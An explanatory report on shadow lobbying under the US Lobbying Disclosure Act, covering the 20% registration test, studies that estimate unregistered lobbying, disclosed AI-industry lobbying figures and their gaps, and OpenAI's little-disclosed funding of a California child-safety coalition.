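# Shadow lobbying and undisclosed technology-industry influence on AI policy

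## What is shadow lobbying, and why does US law leave it undisclosed?

Shadow lobbying is paid work to influence US federal policy by people who do not appear as active lobbyists in reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the 1995 law that sets who must register as a lobbyist and what they must report. These people usually have titles such as policy adviser or strategic consultant. The political scientists Herschel Thomas and Timothy LaPira estimated in 2017 that there are about as many of them as registered lobbyists. This matters for artificial intelligence policy because the usual figures on technology firms' lobbying, both headcounts and dollar amounts, come from LDA reports and so omit whatever those reports leave out.

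The term "shadow lobbying" covers both legal and illegal conduct. Much of it is legal because the person spends too small a share of their hours for a client on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. It is illegal when someone who meets the legal definition, and whose employer is above the money thresholds, stays off the register. Writers on the subject also tend to include activities that never require registration under the LDA, such as advertising campaigns, lobbying in state capitals and talks with career civil servants. The Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying*, an explainer from a nonprofit that campaigned for open government, applies the term to anyone who does advocacy to influence policy "without registering as a lobbyist", which includes both legal and illegal cases. These are hard to tell apart from outside because the difference often depends on a private tally of hours.

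### The legal definition of a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) definition of a lobbyist is one sentence in Title 2 of the U.S. Code, and a person has to meet every part of it. One part requires that a client employ or retain the person "for financial or other compensation", so volunteers are never lobbyists under the LDA.

The paid services must also include more than one lobbying contact. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, a regulation or executive order, the running of a federal programme (including contracts, grants and licences) or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), two phone calls to two officials on the same day meet this requirement, and the second contact may come in a later quarter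 than the first.

Under the 20% test, a person is not a lobbyist for a client if "lobbying activities" take up less than 20% of the time they spend on services to that client over three months. Lobbying activities include contacts as well as the research, planning and coordination intended to support them.

Secondary accounts often get this test wrong. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) introduces it as a share of a person's working time and gives the period as six months, which Congress shortened to three in 2007. The Sunlight Foundation says that either 20% of a person's time or two contacts triggers registration, but the statute requires both. LaPira, in a post for the politics blog The Monkey Cage, compares the threshold to one full day in a normal working week. That fits only a person who works full time for a single client, because the 20% is a share of the time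 spent working for that client. A consultant who works ten hours for a client in a quarter reaches the threshold with two hours of lobbying, while an executive who works 500 hours for one company can lobby for 99 of them, well over two working weeks, and stay below it.

A person must meet every part of the legal definition to count as a lobbyist, so a firm can do a lot of lobbying without employing one. The House guidance gives the example of two lawyers who serve the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying activities, while the other spends 25% but makes no lobbying contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the law firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays for the lobbying.

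The duty to register falls on the employer, or on the lobbyist if self-employed, but small operations are separately exempt based on the money involved. A lobbying firm is exempt for a given client if its lobbying income from that client is no more than $3,500 in a quarter. An organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt if its total lobbying expenses are no more than $16,000 in a quarter. These amounts have applied since January 1, 2025, replacing the $3,000 and $14,000 that appear in older accounts. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) records the change. The statute's text gives the base amounts before adjustment for inflation, $2,500 and $10,000.

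These are low sums for Washington, so the money thresholds probably exempt few serious lobbying efforts, but the 20% test can exempt large ones. A company with no employee who meets the definition of a lobbyist need not register, however much it spends, although an outside firm it hires must register if one of the firm's own people meets the definition.

### How extra work lowers the share

Suppose an AI company pays an adviser for 100 hours of work in a quarter. The adviser spends 15 hours preparing for and making calls to Senate staff about a bill. The other 85 hours are spent on strategy work unrelated to the calls, such as deciding where to open offices and which products to launch abroad. Lobbying makes up only 15% of the work, so the adviser does not legally count as a lobbyist.

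Now suppose the company buys only 50 hours, and the adviser spends the same 15 on the same calls. Lobbying is now 30% of the adviser's work for the company, which makes the adviser a lobbyist. At $400 an hour, the lobbying alone brings in $6,000, above the $3,500 exemption. The adviser therefore has to register, even though the Senate staff heard the same amount of lobbying in both cases.

If an adviser spends *L* hours lobbying for a client and *S* hours on other services for that client, the lobbying share is *L*/(*L* + *S*), which drops below 20% once *S* is more than four times *L*. An adviser who lobbies for 15 hours is therefore still a lobbyist with exactly 60 hours of other work, but has no duty to register with more than 60.

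Work that a client calls "strategy" still counts toward an adviser's lobbying time if its purpose is to support lobbying contacts. The House guidance treats even monitoring a bill as a lobbying activity when the person contemplates future contacts. To keep the lobbying share low, the adviser therefore needs real non-lobbying work, or at least work that can pass for it. But the classification depends on what the person intended at the time, which an outsider can hardly check. LaPira quotes the law professor William Luneburg, who said that a person can do "a hell of a lot of lobbying" for a client on 19% of the time.

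### What a registered company reports, and what falls outside

A registered company's quarterly report names only employees who meet the definition of a lobbyist, but its expense total, under the LDA's own accounting method, must include the cost of all employee time spent on lobbying activities. The House guidance gives the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to see a covered official about a contract. The report does not name the chief executive, who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying, but the total must include the air fare and the corresponding share of salary and benefits. It must also include the cost of the time the research assistant spent writing the talking points.

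A company's lobbying total also includes payments to outsiders for lobbying, even if they don't have to register. If the AI company in the example has its own registered lobbyists, it should include the adviser's fee for the 15 hours, though the adviser's name appears nowhere. For registered companies, shadow lobbying should therefore distort counts of lobbyists more than reported spending. How accurate the spending figure is depends on the company's bookkeeping, since the total is a "good faith estimate" rounded to the nearest $10,000. The total excludes the fee for the adviser's other 85 hours in any case.

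Some communications are not lobbying contacts even when a paid advocate makes them to a covered official. The exemptions include:

- comments in reply to an agency's public notice, such as a proposed rule in the Federal Register, and other written comments filed in a public proceeding
- testimony to a congressional committee
- written answers to an official's request for specific information
- participation in a federal advisory committee
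- speeches, articles and anything else distributed to the public

An exempt communication can still count towards the 20% threshold if it supports a lobbying contact. For example, a lawyer who asks an aide about a bill's status in order to lobby on it the following week is already engaged in lobbying activity.

Whether a conversation counts as a lobbying contact also depends on the official's rank, mainly in the executive branch. In Congress, every member and every employee of a member's office or a committee is a covered official. In the executive branch, the law covers only the President and Vice President, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior officials paid under the federal pay scale called the Executive Schedule, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy or confidential jobs. Most career officials are not covered, including members of the Senior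 Executive Service, the top tier of the permanent civil service, unless they hold one of those posts. A company's representative can therefore talk any number of times to the career staff who draft a rule on AI without making a lobbying contact.

The LDA does not cover lobbying of state legislatures or grassroots campaigns that urge the public to contact their representatives. However, companies may choose to report their expenses under tax-law definitions, which include state and grassroots lobbying but cover fewer executive officials. Companies that choose this method are not allowed to subtract their state and grassroots spending, so two companies' totals may cover different activities.

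### Daschle and Gingrich

The gap is nicknamed the "Daschle loophole" after the best-known shadow lobbyist, Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader of the Senate. After leaving office, he joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser and did not register as a lobbyist. d'Este and colleagues report that the firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. The increase suggests that Daschle brought in business but does not establish it, because the firm had also hired Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, as it built up its lobbying business, according to Roll Call's *The State of K Street*. Daschle registered in early 2016, more than a decade after joining Alston & Bird, having since joined two more firms.

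Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, earned more than $1.6 million as a consultant to the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The work became an issue in the 2012 presidential campaign, when he described it as strategic advice that drew on his training as a historian. His consulting firm received $25,000 a month and, according to d'Este and colleagues, reported to Freddie Mac's public policy and lobbying office. LaPira notes that Gingrich's contract said the work was not lobbying, but the LDA defines lobbying by contacts and hours, regardless of what a contract says. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, nonetheless described the work of both men as legal.

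### Why people avoid registering

Some people avoid registering because of the stigma. Registered lobbyists complained to Roll Call of wearing "a scarlet letter L" while colleagues who attended the same strategy sessions and worked on the same bills cited the 20% test to stay unregistered. Even the lobbyists' trade association, the American League of Lobbyists, renamed itself the Association of Government Relations Professionals.

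The law also made registering as a lobbyist more burdensome. In 2007, after a corruption scandal around the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act. It barred former senators from making lobbying contacts with anyone in Congress for two years, and put one-year limits of varying breadth on senior staff. As d'Este and colleagues point out, these "cooling-off" rules restrict whom a former official may contact, not whether they may register. Their effect on registration is presumably indirect, since a former senator who cannot yet call old colleagues can still advise others on how to approach them. The act also required registered lobbyists to disclose more about campaign contributions, and subjected them to stricter gift rules and heavier penalties. According to the Sunlight Foundation, people registered "just in case" before the act, but political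 lawyers advised them not to afterwards.

An executive order Barack Obama issued in January 2009 gave people a career reason to avoid registering as lobbyists. It barred anyone who had lobbied an agency in the previous two years from taking an appointment there, and in September the administration extended the limits on registered lobbyists to advisory boards and commissions. James Hickey, then president of the trade association, told the Sunlight Foundation that anyone who stood to lose such a job would look carefully at whether they really reached the 20% threshold, and deregister if they could justify it.

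The numbers are consistent with this account but don't prove it. According to the Sunlight Foundation, the number of registered lobbyists fell 22%, from 14,829 in 2007 to 11,504 in 2015, while reported spending fell only 8% from 2009 to 2015. A weak economy and a gridlocked Congress could explain part of the decline. A study by the Center for Responsive Politics, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, provides stronger evidence. It found that more than 46% of the people who were active lobbyists in 2011 and reported no activity in 2012 still worked for the same employer, though some of them may really have changed what they did there.

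### Who checks

Firms report the share of time their employees spend lobbying, but nobody outside the firm measures the hours, and the LDA has no special record-keeping rules. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House review the reports for accuracy and completeness, but this review covers only people who have already registered, and neither office can enforce the law. When a filer ignores a warning for 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

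The same is true of the annual audit by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For the latest, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO sampled 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports and asked the filers for supporting documents. It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports and all the individual lobbyists for 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government post. These figures do not cover shadow lobbyists. The LDA does not require GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, and GAO left the question outside the audit's scope. The Sunlight Foundation cites a 1991 GAO study, conducted under the law that the LDA replaced, that found more than 10,000 unregistered lobbyists. James Thurber, a scholar of lobbying at American University, told the foundation that GAO still has the authority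 to look for them.

Enforcement has mostly consisted of getting lobbyists to file overdue reports. GAO found that the US Attorney's Office had received 12,391 referrals for unfiled reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025, and that the filer had complied by December 2025 in about 46% of them. The maximum penalties are a civil fine of $200,000 per violation and five years in prison for a knowing and corrupt one, but officials reported no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025. Earlier civil cases also concerned missing reports. The Justice Department's *Lobbying Firm Agrees to Pay $125,000 Civil Penalty* (2015) says that Carmen Group's settlement was the largest under the LDA up to then. In 2013, the government had won a $200,000 default judgment against another firm, Biassi Business Services.

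The first criminal prosecution under the LDA came in 2020, 25 years after the law passed, against Jack Abramoff. *Department of Justice Announces First Known Criminal Prosecution* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2020) describes charges that he lobbied without registering for a client in the marijuana industry and for an undercover FBI agent posing as a businessperson. Abramoff pleaded guilty that July, both to the lobbying charge and to conspiracy over a cryptocurrency fraud.

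## How did Thomas and LaPira count shadow lobbyists, and how far can the count be trusted?

No public body looks for people who stay off the register, so Thomas and LaPira used Lobbyists.info, a commercial directory of people who work in government affairs in Washington. The directory had 31,967 entries in 2012, and they drew 367 of these at random. LaPira writes in *Estimating the Size & Nature of the Lobbying Industry in Washington* that three students then searched the internet for information on each person and recorded their current job and any earlier work for the federal government.

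Thomas and LaPira classed 285 of the 367 as policy advocates, their term for anyone in the private sector paid to influence public policy, registered or not. Most of the others worked on elections, and a few worked for the federal government. The authors then divided the policy advocates by whether they had reported lobbying under the LDA in 2012. LaPira's slides on the study give the results and scale them up to the whole directory:

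| Group | People in sample | Share of policy advocates | Estimate for whole directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and active in 2012 | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Not registered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |
| Registered earlier, inactive in 2012 | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
| Total | 285 | 100% | 24,832 |

Thomas and LaPira count both unregistered and inactive people as shadow lobbyists. That makes 149 people in the sample, or about 12,982 in the whole directory, compared with 11,850 registered lobbyists.

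The slides compare the second figure with the actual number of registered lobbyists in 2012, which was 12,389. The estimate was about 4% too low. This close match suggests that the sample represents the directory well, but it is not evidence that the directory lists the right number of unregistered people. The directory's publisher told Thomas and LaPira that it takes names from LDA reports, among other sources, so the directory should list nearly all registered lobbyists however well it covers unregistered ones.

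Thomas and LaPira's conclusion changed slightly between versions. In the abstract of a 2013 draft, posted on Election Law Blog, they estimated that more people work "under the radar" than disclose what they do. *Shadow lobbyists and the revolving door* (LaPira, 2013) also stated that shadow lobbyists outnumbered registered ones. The 2017 journal article states only that the numbers are equal.

The margin of error supports the 2017 wording. LaPira's *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* gives the shadow share as 52.3%, plus or minus 5.1 percentage points. That margin is right for a sample of 367, but the share was calculated from 285 people, for which the margin is about 5.8 points. The range is therefore 46.5% to 58.1%, so the sample cannot show whether shadow lobbyists were the majority.

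### Who counts as a shadow lobbyist

A directory listing does not prove that someone lobbies, which is probably a bigger problem for the count than sampling error. Besides using LDA reports, the publisher searches for people in political advocacy and accepts entries from organisations, some of which treat a listing as advertising. The count could be too high if firms list staff who rarely lobby in order to look well connected, or too low if consultants stay out of the directory to avoid attention.

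"Policy advocate" is also a much broader category than "lobbyist" in the LDA. As d'Este and colleagues point out, it can include think-tank staff and people who write reports or run public relations campaigns without contacting an official. Using an even broader definition, James Thurber told the Sunlight Foundation that around 100,000 people work in lobbying and advocacy in Washington, about four times Thomas and LaPira's total, though the foundation does not explain how he arrived at this figure.

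The result also depends on the 52 inactive people. Thomas and LaPira did not distinguish those who had formally deregistered from those who had only stopped filing reports, and some may actually have stopped lobbying. Roll Call's *Street talk the curious cases of vanishing lobbyists* (2013) quotes one such person, Newberry of the law firm Patton Boggs, who said running the partnership had become a full-time job. Other registered lobbyists at the firm had taken over the clients.

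Without the 52, the shadow share falls to 97 of 233 (about 42%), or roughly seven shadow lobbyists for every ten registered ones.

The true share may lie in between. In the Center for Responsive Politics study, 46% of newly inactive lobbyists kept the same employer. If the same share of the 52 were still lobbying, the shadow share would be about 47%. This is a rough estimate, since people can stay with an employer and stop lobbying, or move to a new one and continue. The students had looked up what the 52 were doing at the time, and Thomas and LaPira still classed them all as policy advocates, which suggests that most had not left the field.

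All the data come from 2012, when the Obama administration's limits on hiring lobbyists gave people an unusually strong reason not to register. The ratio may have been different in other years.

The count also does not estimate how many people broke the law. Thomas and LaPira write that they wanted to measure how widely people avoid disclosure, not to identify individual violations. They could not have identified violations from online biographies, which do not show how many hours a person spent lobbying or which officials they contacted.

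### The $6.7 billion estimate

LaPira also used the headcount to estimate how much money organisations spend on lobbying, including the part they do not disclose. The calculation has two steps:

- Reported lobbying spending in 2012 was $3.33 billion. Divided by 12,389 registered lobbyists, this comes to about $268,500 each.
- Multiplied by all 24,832 policy advocates, registered or not, $268,500 comes to about $6.7 billion.

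In 2014, LaPira put total lobbying spending at "probably $7 billion" in an interview quoted in James Madison University's *The lobbying economy is twice as big as we think* (2014). Shadow lobbyists account for about $3.5 billion of that.

The estimate assumes that each shadow lobbyist accounts for as much spending as a registered one. LaPira states this assumption, but the study has no data on what anyone paid a shadow lobbyist.

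The assumption that shadow lobbyists account for as much lobbying money per person as registered lobbyists probably makes the estimate too high. Many shadow lobbyists are unregistered because lobbying is a small part of their work. If they accounted for a fifth as much per person, their share would be about $0.7 billion and the total about $4 billion.

The calculation also counts some money twice. The expenses that registered companies report include lobbying by unregistered employees and outsiders, so the $3.33 billion already includes some spending on shadow lobbying. LaPira's method attributes all of that money to registered lobbyists, then adds another sum for shadow lobbyists.

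Pay is another reason for doubt. Sunlight Foundation's *K Street pays top dollar for revolving door talent* (2014) found that clients pay significantly more for lobbyists with government experience, which shadow lobbyists are less likely to have. It also estimated that the median lobbyist for hire brought in $179,667 in 2012, a third less than LaPira's average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LaPira's includes spending by companies that employ their own lobbyists and is a mean, which a few very large spenders can raise far above what is typical.

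Some shadow lobbyists, such as Gingrich at $300,000 a year, cost more than the average. But according to LaPira, former members of Congress make up only about 1% of policy advocates, so fees like his are weak evidence about the group as a whole.

In the 2017 article, Thomas and LaPira acknowledge a different problem, which is that organisations can choose among three ways to calculate their lobbying expenses. They treat the resulting errors as random. If they are right, the $3.33 billion figure is more reliable, but this does not help to show what shadow lobbyists cost.

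### Who registers

Former politicians like Daschle and Gingrich are not typical shadow lobbyists. Thomas and LaPira found that registered lobbyists were more likely than shadow lobbyists to have worked in government and to specialise in lobbying Congress. Even so, 41% of the policy advocates who had worked in the federal government reported no lobbying.

Among these former government employees, people who had worked in Congress were much more likely to report lobbying, and those who had worked in executive agencies were much less likely to. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

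LaPira attributes this to what people in Washington consider lobbying. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. People saw work on it as lobbying while it was a bill in Congress, but not once agencies were writing regulations to carry it out.

The law may explain much of the pattern, because written comments on a proposed rule and conversations with most career agency staff do not count as lobbying contacts. Former agency staff who work on regulations may therefore have little lobbying to report.

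Thomas and LaPira conclude that lobbying disclosure laws may be becoming obsolete as policymaking moves from Congress to federal agencies and the states. Their data support part of this argument, since former agency staff seem to report less. But data from one year cannot show that disclosure is getting worse, and a directory of people in Washington reveals little about lobbying in the states.

### What happens to revenue when a shadow lobbyist joins a firm

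d'Este and colleagues looked for signs of shadow lobbying in the revenue that lobbying firms report under the LDA. The latest version of their working paper, revised in February 2024, covers 1998 to 2012. The authors used congressional payroll records and career biographies to find former members of Congress and former staff, except the most junior, who joined these firms but did not register.

They found 104 such people. The main analysis covers the 43 who worked at 129 large firms, those averaging at least ten registered lobbyists. Small firms employed another 47, but many of them reported lobbying revenue only occasionally, which makes it hard to compare their revenue before and after someone joined.

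The basic model can be written as:

ln(*revenue*) = *firm effect* + *period effect* + *β* × *shadow lobbyists* + *λ* × *registered lobbyists*

The firm effect captures lasting differences between firms, and the period effect captures changes that affect all firms at once. *β* is then roughly the proportional change in a firm's revenue when it gains one shadow lobbyist and its number of registered lobbyists stays the same.

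The estimate of *β* is 0.202, which means about 22% more revenue. The increase falls to about 17% if the model allows each firm its own growth trend, and to about 12% if it uses one-year changes. The authors summarise the effect as 10–20%. In an early report on the project, Draca put it at 8–10%.

Thomas and LaPira tracked firms' revenue before and after shadow lobbyists joined or left, to test whether the hires raised revenue or firms hired former officials because business was already growing. Revenue was fairly flat beforehand and jumped when the change happened. Firms also did not take on more registered lobbyists at the same time, which they might have done if they were responding to a surge in demand.

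Thomas and LaPira also ran a placebo test to see whether any unregistered employee would raise revenue in the same way. They took random samples from 4,969 unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress and found no reliable effect. The effect was larger for very senior employees, but still statistically weak. The test therefore makes it unlikely that ordinary support staff explain the result, but it is less conclusive about senior people who bring in business for reasons unrelated to Congress.

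Most of the extra revenue came from new clients. Each additional shadow lobbyist was associated with about 15% more clients, or six more at an average firm. The authors argue that this rules out prestige as the main explanation, because prestige would let a firm charge its existing clients more. But a famous name could also attract new clients, and the firm's registered lobbyists would then do the lobbying for them. The study shows that these former officials are valuable to lobbying firms, but it doesn't show that they lobby.

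Thomas and LaPira acknowledge that their study also doesn't settle whether shadow lobbyists break the law. They estimate that a shadow lobbyist raises revenue by about as much as a median registered lobbyist who used to work in Congress. Shadow lobbyists must therefore either be exceptionally good at lobbying or spend more than the permitted fifth of their time on it.

However, a former senator who leaves calls to officials to colleagues can legally plan a client's lobbying campaign full-time without registering. The revenue effect could therefore be as large as the authors estimate even if no one broke the law.

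Nor does the effect clearly extend beyond large firms. For small and medium-sized firms, the estimates were mostly imprecise and, if anything, negative.

### How much money is involved

Across all 129 large firms, d'Este and colleagues attribute 1.8% of lobbying revenue to shadow lobbyists, or about $149 million over the whole period. This is about $1.7 million for each year that a shadow lobbyist worked at one of these firms. They attribute 38.3% of revenue to the growing number of registered lobbyists who had worked in Congress. At the firms that employed shadow lobbyists, the two shares are 6.5% and 50.5%.

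Readers may come across older figures from the abstract of the 2020 version, in which d'Este and colleagues attributed 4.9% of the increase in the sector's revenue to shadow lobbyists and 24.0% to registered former officials. The introduction to the latest version still describes the 6.5% as a share of revenue changes, but the formula for it divides by total revenue.

Thomas and LaPira call the 1.8% a measure of "unaccounted for influence". All of the money it covers is lobbying revenue that firms reported under the LDA, and only the shadow lobbyists' names are missing from the public record. Both the public record and the study would omit any fees that a firm classed as strategic advice rather than lobbying.

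D'Este and colleagues found far fewer shadow lobbyists than Thomas and LaPira did. By 2012, the large firms that employed shadow lobbyists had about one for every 26 registered lobbyists, while Thomas and LaPira estimated roughly one for one across Washington. The results are compatible because D'Este and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They counted only people who had worked in Congress, and left out former staff who had ever registered as lobbyists. Their revenue analysis also leaves out companies' own lobbying departments and organisations that do not register, such as some think tanks. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound.

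Neither study appears to have been replicated. In 2026, d'Este's website still listed the revenue study as a working paper. The study cites Thomas and LaPira's estimate without challenging it, and comes closest to disputing it by noting how broad the definition of a policy advocate is.

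## What do the disclosed figures on AI lobbying show, and what do they leave out?

Organisations that compile figures on AI lobbying from LDA reports count different things. Some add up what AI companies spend on federal lobbying on any subject. Others add up what lobbying firms earn from clients for AI-related work, or count the lobbyists who report such work. A company's total should already include the fees it pays to lobbying firms, so adding the firms' earnings to it would count some money twice.

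### What AI companies spend

In the latest figures, for July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Their spending was 22% higher than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

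Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to the Semafor article *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

For the second quarter, Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform, gives separate figures for each company:

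| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These numbers don't fit well with POGO's. If $7.5 million was a 22% increase, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. An Albanian news report, 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), also gives a lower third-quarter total of almost $6 million.

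The reason for the gap is unclear. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reported income to the companies' own totals, which would count those fees twice. The rise in spending is less doubtful, since 24 Orë also reports that all three companies spent more than ever before.

A company's total covers all its federal lobbying, whatever the subject. Most of Anthropic's probably relates to AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the company's main issues in the second quarter. Meta also has social media businesses to defend, so an unknown part of its $5.9 million is unrelated to AI.

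### What lobbying firms earn from AI work

Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The reporters searched LDA reports for a list of keywords and added up the income listed in the matching reports.

This method can overstate AI lobbying in two ways. The keywords include "machine learning" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". And firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so a client's whole fee can count as AI income even if AI was one topic among many.

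A post by cainhillier on the personal blog *Feeling the Elephant* cites a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to the firm West Front Strategies in the last quarter of 2024. The firm's report lists AI in the same entry as cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance, and has further entries on antitrust and patents. The report doesn't show whether AI took up most of the work or a single conversation.

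The $130 million is also too low in one respect. Bloomberg Government left out the reports that companies file for their own lobbying, so the total excludes the cost of in-house lobbyists, who do much of the lobbying for large technology companies.

Some of this money does not promote the interests of AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, a songwriters' and publishers' group, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

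### How many lobbyists work on AI

In the most detailed headcount, *Generative Influence*, the consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI issues in 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). That was 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists counted by the nonprofit OpenSecrets, up from 11% in 2022.

The count of 3,570 lobbyists comes from a search of LDA reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, plus a few related terms. About 90% of the lobbyists found in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. One mention in a year was enough to be counted, so the total includes people who worked on AI full-time and people who raised it once.

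The number of lobbyists who report AI work is a poor measure of how much effort goes into it. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 55 lobbyists who reported AI work for Meta in 2025, while Issue One counted 86 Meta lobbyists on all issues in the second quarter of 2026. The periods differ, but most of Meta's lobbyists seem to do some work on AI, which may take up only a small part of their time.

Some of the growth since 2022 may also come from a change in wording. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government, "Every client has AI embedded now." A hospital group that lobbied on diagnostic software in 2021 might now describe the same work as AI lobbying.

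A keyword search also misses AI lobbying that firms describe in other words. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge this and give the example of "energy infrastructure", which could mean data centres or pipelines. Broader search terms bring in irrelevant reports. When cainhillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption, meaning federal law that would override state AI laws, nearly all the matches concerned financial institutions.

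The reports list the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted, but not the official. Anthropic's disclosures for the second quarter of 2026, for example, show contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios. They don't show whether the company spoke to a junior aide or a cabinet secretary, or how often.

It is therefore hard to say whether these figures overstate or understate AI lobbying. They are better evidence of growth, since spending, income and headcounts have all risen, though changes in wording may exaggerate the rise in income and headcounts.

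### Paid advice without registration

These figures leave out, for example, the work that Forbes Tate Partners does on AI messaging strategy for TurbineOne, a company that develops AI for defence. Forbes Tate was among the top 20 lobbying firms by AI-related income in 2025, but it is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees are not public, Bloomberg Government reports.

Only the fees are undisclosed in this case. TurbineOne's chief executive, Ian Kalin, openly discussed the relationship with Forbes Tate and said his company needed "expert guides" to navigate Washington. There is no finding that Forbes Tate should have registered, and giving only messaging advice doesn't require registration.

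This is close to what Thomas and LaPira meant by shadow lobbying, but their headcount might not include it. If the people advising TurbineOne are registered for other clients, Thomas and LaPira's method would count them as registered, even though their work for TurbineOne doesn't appear in any LDA report.

Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which was announced in November 2025 and includes Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tanglis and O'Grady noted that, as of early 2026, the coalition had not appeared in LDA lobbying reports. It was only a few months old by then and may not have done any lobbying that required registration. Its membership and leadership were public.

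### Former energy regulators

Data centres need large amounts of electricity, so their owners have a strong interest in the rules for connecting to the grid and paying for power. The main federal regulator is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Tanglis and O'Grady identify three former members of the commission who now have ties to the data-centre or electricity business:

- Rich Glick, a former chairman, has a consulting firm called GQS. It represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in discussions at PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.
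- Allison Clements is a partner at ASG, a consulting firm that works to promote data centres.
- Neil Chatterjee, another former chairman, is on the advisory board of AiDASH, which makes tools for electric utilities.

Glick's case is the clearest example of influence outside the LDA. In PJM's stakeholder process, interested parties negotiate the rules of the electricity market, which affect what data centres pay and how quickly they can connect. But PJM is not a federal agency, so talking to its staff or other participants is not a lobbying contact.

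The evidence on Clements and Chatterjee is weaker. Clements's job shows that her firm works for data-centre interests, but not that she tries to influence officials herself. Chatterjee's link to data centres is indirect, since AiDASH sells to utilities.

None of the three appears to have hidden anything. Tanglis and O'Grady say that this kind of work won't show up in lobbying data, but they don't say that it was secret or that anyone had to register. The Data Center Coalition has registered lobbyists, who reported lobbying the White House and other agencies in 2025. Those reports show that the coalition was lobbying on data centres, but they don't mention its work at PJM.

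### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In California, some child-safety groups endorsed a campaign without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. The campaign grew out of a dispute over how to regulate children's use of chatbots. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored and that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed competing ballot measures.

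On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it would ban advertising targeted at children and require companies to use age assurance technology, which estimates or checks a user's age. OpenAI's role was public. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, discussed the partnership in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and the Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

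OpenAI was much less visible in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which sought support from other groups. The San Francisco Standard broke the story, which Gizmodo summarises in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, but the coalition left the company out of its messages to potential supporters and its website marketing.

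The fullest summary of what supporters received is a blog post for a VPN company, *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026). It reports that emails in February described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer. By March, when the coalition was asking groups to endorse general principles for AI child safety, the small print no longer appeared.

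Two of the 14 organisations listed as members at the coalition's launch resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join.

OpenAI's support for the measure was public, but some groups did not know who was funding the coalition that asked for their endorsement. Anyone who relied on the coalition's website could also have mistaken the coalition for an independent effort by child-safety groups.

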